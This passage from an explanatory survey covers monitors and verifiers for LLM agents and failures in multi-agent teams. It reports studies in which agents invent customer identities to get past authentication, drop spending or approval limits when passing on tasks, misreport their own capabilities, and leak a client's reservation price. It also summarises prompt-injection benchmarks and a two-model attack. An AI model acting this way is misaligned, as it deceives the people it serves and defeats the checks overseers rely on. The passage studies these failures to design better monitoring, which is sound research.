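Stopping a forbidden database query just before it runs is good enough, but intervening at the last moment may be too late for a car already going too fast for a wet bend. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation in advance so that the system can intervene earlier.

The monitor reduces each situation to one of a small number of symbolic states. From past runs it learns how often each state follows another, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. An invented chain for the customer-service agent might have these probabilities:

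| Current state | Customer identified | Customer refuses to identify themselves | Back to unidentified | Violation | Conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | 0.90 | 0.08 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Refused | – | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Let u be the probability that a conversation with an unidentified customer eventually leads to a violation, and r the same probability after a refusal. If no violation can follow once the customer has been identified or the conversation has ended, then

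u = 0.02 + 0.08 × r

r = 0.30 + 0.50 × u

The solution is u ≈ 0.05 and r ≈ 0.32. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor would intervene as soon as the customer refuses, even though the agent has not yet proposed any forbidden call. It might, for example, hand the conversation to a person.

*ProbGuard* reports that, in tests with embodied agents and autonomous driving, the method can improve safety while preserving task performance. Its predictions do not guarantee safety, however. The chain describes past behaviour, so a new LLM or a changed prompt can make its probabilities wrong. If a state leaves out an important detail, the chain also gives the same estimate for safe and dangerous situations. Blocking at the last moment works for the authentication rule, so prediction could supplement Agent-C's check but would be a poor replacement for it.

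### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, also used τ-bench but reached a much less encouraging result. Their main measure is the safe success rate. For n runs it is

SSR = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

where successᵢ is 1 if run i completed the task, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke a safety rule at least once. A run therefore counts only if it succeeded without any violation. Agent-C's utility measures essentially the same thing.

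They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner before each call and as a verifier after it. One verifier had general instructions, and the other also had the shop's or airline's rules. If the verifier rejected a call, the model could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last version went through anyway.

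| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the paper reports that the verifier stopped 94.1% of the calls that broke a rule, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all four cases. The verifier with general instructions did slightly better in one case, at 5.3%.

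The "tax" is the extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM reads and writes. Some of the extra tokens come from the planner, which the simplest set-up lacks.

Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates to the agents' inability to recover. Blocking a call prevents one violation, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to reach the goal, and these models seldom did. This explanation is generally plausible, but the evidence for it is thin in places. For example, the reported recovery rate of zero for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks rests on three safety rejections. The rule about three rejections doesn't explain much either, because it came into play in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

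A more direct cause is that the models made up identities. In one shop task, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to the paper, the tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. The audit found invented or otherwise unsupported data in 93.7% of the model's shop runs.

The verifier could hardly have prevented this, because its instructions were to approve every call that searches for a customer. The 94% must therefore refer mostly to other violations. If the verifier had stopped 94% of all violations but still let one through in more than nine runs in ten, it would have blocked about 14 calls per run, but the study recorded little more than one rejection per run.

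The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition counted any identifier that did not come from data the agent had retrieved, with no exception for an order number the customer typed in. The paper also describes an airline run as a safe success. In that run, GPT-OSS-20B asks for the customer's ID, accepts the verifier's objection to a refund and passes the case to a person. However, the results table lists no safe successes for that model with that verifier.

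### Two opposite results on the same benchmark

Both studies used the same 165 ordinary tasks, so the tasks do not explain the difference in results. Most of the difference existed before any enforcement. Without a verifier, the models tested by Sah and colleagues completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, even Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of those models, completed 11% to 12% of tasks safely without help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 77% of the shop tasks. The studies used different models and different rules for what counts as a violation, and the simulated customer was a small model in one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the other.

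Agent-C replaces a forbidden call while the verifier only blocks it, but this difference affected utility much less than enforcement itself did. Kamath and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B. When Agent-C could delete part of a call and have the model rewrite it, utility was 42% on the shop tasks and 39% on the airline tasks. When it could only discard the call and ask the model again, utility was 37% on both. Replacement added three to six percentage points, compared with about 25 from enforcement of either kind.

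The information available to the checker probably matters more. Agent-C's authentication rule compares the lookup result with the order's owner, so an invented identity that matches no account cannot open an order. The LLM verifier received a written policy and had to judge each call from the text. Sah and colleagues recommend adding a program that rejects any identifier with no source in the earlier tool results, which would bring their system closer to Agent-C. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other by running both systems with the same models, customers and audit.

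"Enforcement doesn't lead to safe success" is too broad a conclusion to draw from the verifier study alone. The verifier barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and it slightly raised GLM-4-9B's safe success rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the result to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but the models had almost no safe successes even when nothing blocked them. The review also says that the finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

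The strongest models tested in the two studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and are no longer the newest. It is not established whether later models show the same gains or failures. Better models may break fewer rules without help and recover more easily from a rejected call, which would reduce the overhead of enforcement but would not change Agent-C's guarantee.

### What a monitor can learn from recorded runs

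A monitor can check a rule about earlier events only if it has a record of them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this information existing benchmarks contain in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal formulas that can include data and time limits, and did not run any agents themselves.

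The recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other content that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless one at a time. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for a type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. For deletion, the rule is

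□ (delete(x) → ◆ approved(x))

The monitor flagged 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). It also flagged 36 of 123 legitimate runs (29.3%). The false alarm rate was highest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the monitor flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of legitimate runs, because both involve sending money.

These false alarms occur because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the second half of each rule is always false and the monitor flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. The monitor itself is not at fault, since two other tools, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks.

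The monitor raised fewer false alarms when the recordings contained relevant history. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that allows transfers to anyone who already appears in the account's records. False alarms from the payment rule fell from 11 to six in 25 legitimate runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. This trade-off is reasonable if a person has to review each alarm, but most banks would still find it unacceptable to block a quarter of legitimate payments. The history must also be trustworthy, and an attacker may have written part of it.

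Other errors came from translating tool names into types of action. The monitor counted tools with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in their names as approvals, including those with "Slack" in their names. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. On a third benchmark, R-Judge, the general rules flagged 16% of safe runs and only 24% of unsafe ones, mostly because the harm lay in what the agent wrote, not in the actions it took.

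In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 18% it came at that call. A system that blocks calls could in principle have stopped these attacks. But a replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a blocked call, and the verifier study found that many runs went wrong at that point.

None of the three benchmarks records the time of each call, so researchers cannot use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve items for every event, including the time, the source of the data, an approval number and the state of the system before and after. They checked 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the customer and the agent take turns, and found that in 52.5% the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.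 In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so the approval field would stay empty.

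## Teams of LLM agents: failures that checks on single agents miss

Agent-C and the other monitors each check one agent's actions. Suppose a company has £1,000 for a conference and gives the job to two LLM agents. Agent A books rooms and agent B orders equipment. Each may spend up to £600, because nobody expects both to need that much. Two monitors enforce these rules:

□ (spent_A ≤ 600)

□ (spent_B ≤ 600)

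A spends £550 and B spends £480. Neither monitor finds a violation, but the company has spent £1,030. It needed a property of the group:

□ (spent_A + spent_B ≤ 1,000)

Neither monitor can check this, because neither receives both amounts. The company's bank could, and so could a payment service that handles both agents' purchases.

Giving each agent a £500 limit would make the separate checks sufficient, but A's monitor would then block the £550 booking even if B needed only £300. The limits would also stop working if the team grew, and LLM agents can often start other agents to help them. If A started two helpers, each with a £500 limit, the four limits would add up to £2,000.

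A shared balance avoids both problems, provided that checking it and reserving money form one indivisible step. Otherwise, with £300 left, both agents could check the balance, find enough for a £200 purchase and pay, much as the two robots collided in the corridor. With reservations, the payment service preserves an invariant:

spent + reserved + available = 1,000

None of the three amounts can be negative, so the company never spends more than £1,000. The proof holds for any number of agents and any LLM. It assumes that every payment goes through the service and that no purchase costs more than its reservation. An agent with a company credit card would break the first assumption.

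### How teams of LLM agents fail

A spending limit is easy to write down once somebody thinks of it. To find out what else goes wrong in teams, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected traces of runs from seven frameworks for building such teams. They studied 150 traces closely and developed a list of 14 failure modes, known as MAST. Annotators who labelled traces independently reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The full collection has 1,642 traces, and an LLM did the large-scale labelling, so the 0.88 does not measure the accuracy of most labels.

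| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

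Many of these failures can also occur in a single agent, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. Ignoring another agent's input and withholding information clearly involve a second agent, but together they make up less than 3% of the failures. The true share may be higher, because annotators can recognise withheld information only if they know the agent had it.

Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, a team of agents that play the roles in a software company, while keeping the same LLM. Defining the roles more clearly raised task success by 9.4%, and checking the program against the overall task raised it by 15.6%. A team's design therefore matters as well as the model, although neither change removed all the failures.

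*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs included a faulty check of the result, compared with 14% of successful runs. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has often passed a faulty check. Comparing failed and successful runs is still more informative than studying failures alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes only runs with incorrect answers, so it cannot show how often the same kinds of exchange are harmless.

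MAST also leaves out many problems that developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen failures from GitHub and judged that 39 did not fit any MAST mode. A second method, which compared types of failure instead of individual cases, gave 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Agents that work for different people

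Newer models still have serious problems when the agents represent different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only through messages. In some scenarios the agents shared a goal, and in others they were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller.

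When agents passed on part of a task, they often loosened, tightened or dropped its limits, such as price ceilings, caps on contract renewals and approval requirements. Agents could also drop the company's £1,000 limit, so the payment service has to enforce it whether or not they pass it on.

The agents also often failed to get information from one another. They usually asked for a document only if the task description said that another agent had it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although an agent it had never contacted had the file. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, especially in larger teams.

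Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent wrongly reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with typed commands. When the other agents accept such a claim, no agent tries again. Some of these checks are difficult in the scenarios because only one agent may be able to reach a source, but the others could still ask it for evidence.

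The final result can hide such failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore evaluated separately what happened in each agent's environment, whether the result was correct, and how each agent treated the person or organisation it represented. An agent that delivers a correct contract after revealing its client's highest acceptable price passes the evaluation of the result but fails the evaluation of how it treated its client.

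Teams can also weaken good information even when no agent lies. In one case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, each agent built on the previous one's work, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Restricting which tools each agent could call would not have prevented either failure.

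### Messages that a program can check

Older agent systems restrict what agents can say to one another. The standards of FIPA, an organisation that standardised agent communication around 2000, give each message a type, such as "request", "agree", "refuse" or "inform". With these types, the protocol for a purchase could look like this:

| Message | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| request(job 17, projector, limit £300) | The sender has reserved at least £300 |
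| agree(job 17) | There is an open request for job 17 |
| inform(job 17, paid £280) | The receiver agreed to the job, and the price is within the limit |

An LLM agent might instead write, "Could you get us a projector for about £300? A bit more is fine if it's a good one." No program can determine from this whether £340 is acceptable. Two LLMs could interpret the request differently, and either might change it when passing the job on.

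Cemri and colleagues suggest giving messages defined intentions and parameters, partly because this makes formal checks possible. They don't expect a standard format alone to fix misunderstandings. A message in the right format can also be false, for example if it reports a payment of £280 when the agent paid £380, so the checker should compare the reported amount with the payment service's records.

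A strict format can cause failures too. *MASLab* (2025) analysed AgentVerse, in which an LLM must first specify a team's members in a fixed format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 53% of failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. However, a program can detect a format error immediately and ask for the message again, while a misunderstood sentence may go unnoticed until money has been lost.

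Once messages follow a protocol, a model checker can check the protocol without analysing the LLM. Suppose each agent is idle, waiting for a reservation or holding one, and every purchase costs £100. The available balance then has 11 possible values, so two agents give at most 3 × 3 × 11 = 99 states. Ten agents give at most 649,539, which is still easy to check. In the model, an agent can send any permitted message at any time, so the model over-approximates the behaviour of every LLM, provided that the payment service rejects all other messages.

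Such a check could reveal that an agent that stops working keeps its money reserved forever, like the train that never reports leaving the tunnel. Letting reservations expire would release the money, but if a reservation expires while its payment is on the way to the bank, the service may offer the same money to another agent, and the company can overspend again. A model that includes delayed payments would expose this problem before the system handles real money. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* instead checks messages as agents send them, which takes less work.

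A model checker can also check plans that an LLM proposes for several robots, because each plan is a finite list of steps. For example, an LLM might tell robot A to hold the lift on the upper floor until a crate arrives, and robot B to bring the crate up in the lift. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, but together they leave both robots waiting forever.

If a third robot joins them and each has five steps, the steps can interleave in 756,756 orders. But each robot has completed between zero and five steps at any point, so there are only 6³ = 216 combinations of progress. A model checker can check all of these almost instantly and find the deadlock, and the LLM can then propose another plan. The result applies only to the plan that was checked, and it depends on the model including the lift. If the LLM changes the plan during the job, the new version has to be checked too.

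### Eight assumptions behind testing

Free-text messages between agents also make a team harder to test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for systems that help commanders direct their forces in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that LLM agents weaken all eight, so accurate test results may no longer support conclusions about the system in use. They acknowledge that they inferred this from descriptions of the methods and the agents, not from experiments. The argument is stronger for some assumptions than for others.

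Testers assume that they can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a few cases from each. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that reassigns military units. The class "reassign a unit" could include both moving a maintenance unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who samples only the first move misses the dangerous one. The tester could avoid this by grouping moves by what they leave unprotected, but would have to think of that distinction first, and an agent that acts in many steps requires many more distinctions. Coverage metrics have the same weakness, because they reflect only the distinctions the tester has made.

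A second assumption is that testers can specify the inputs. An LLM agent chooses which sources to consult, so some of its inputs are unknown until the test runs, and a retrieved document may contain instructions from an attacker. Testers can replay recorded answers, but recordings don't cover new queries. This is a strong objection to the assumption for agents that search freely, but a much weaker one for agents limited to a few trusted databases.

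The assumption that a system's tools and connections stay fixed is easier to restore, because engineers can enforce it. An agent that can add tools or start other agents may soon differ from the version that passed the tests. A permission policy can block such changes until someone has tested them, though this reduces the flexibility that leads people to choose LLM agents.

Testers also assume that repeated runs are independent samples of the same process. Richard and colleagues object that each step in an agent's run influences the next, which can make results vary more but does not make one run depend on another. If testers restore the same model, memory and surroundings each time, 3,000 successful runs still support the claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. Contact between runs is more serious. If the 3,000 runs came from 30 groups whose members copied one another, they might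 support only a claim of fewer than one failure in ten. Testers therefore have to check that runs are independent before counting them as separate evidence.

The fifth assumption, that test results remain valid until someone changes the software, fails for agents with lasting memory. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps track of ships and aircraft for successive watches of naval officers. It passes on observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. Its memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Clearing the memory would restore the tested state but defeat the purpose of the system.

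Tests also assume a fixed objective. An agent may change its priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander, and the two changes can look identical. In a test, evaluators can run the same case with and without the new intelligence and compare the results, but they can't do this during an operation. Rules that apply regardless of the objective, such as a spending limit, avoid the problem.

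The most important assumption in testing teams is that tests of individual agents help to predict how the team will behave. This assumption might fail if three agents produced plans for supplies, attacks and reconnaissance that were each valid but assumed different positions for the same forces. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Because the attacker chose how to combine the models, the 43% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary teams fail, but the experiment shows that components can be safe individually and unsafe in combination. Contracts between modules could make tests of individual agents more informative about the team. For example, if every plan had to state positions and times in fixed fields, a program could find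 the contradiction between the three plans.

Testing the whole team is also necessary, but it takes many runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system and intervene in time. When an agent makes recommendations faster than an officer can study them, approval can become routine. A high approval rate may then mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. In an exercise, evaluators could also insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the officer rejects.

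To test how errors spread through a team, Richard and colleagues suggest introducing faults into the messages between agents and using MAST's 14 failure modes as a coverage target. This resembles the coverage-driven tests of the table-assembly robot, which ran as much of its code as possible but did not find more faults. Tests could cover all 14 modes and still miss most of the failures in the GitHub sample, because at least 33 of those 50 did not fit MAST.
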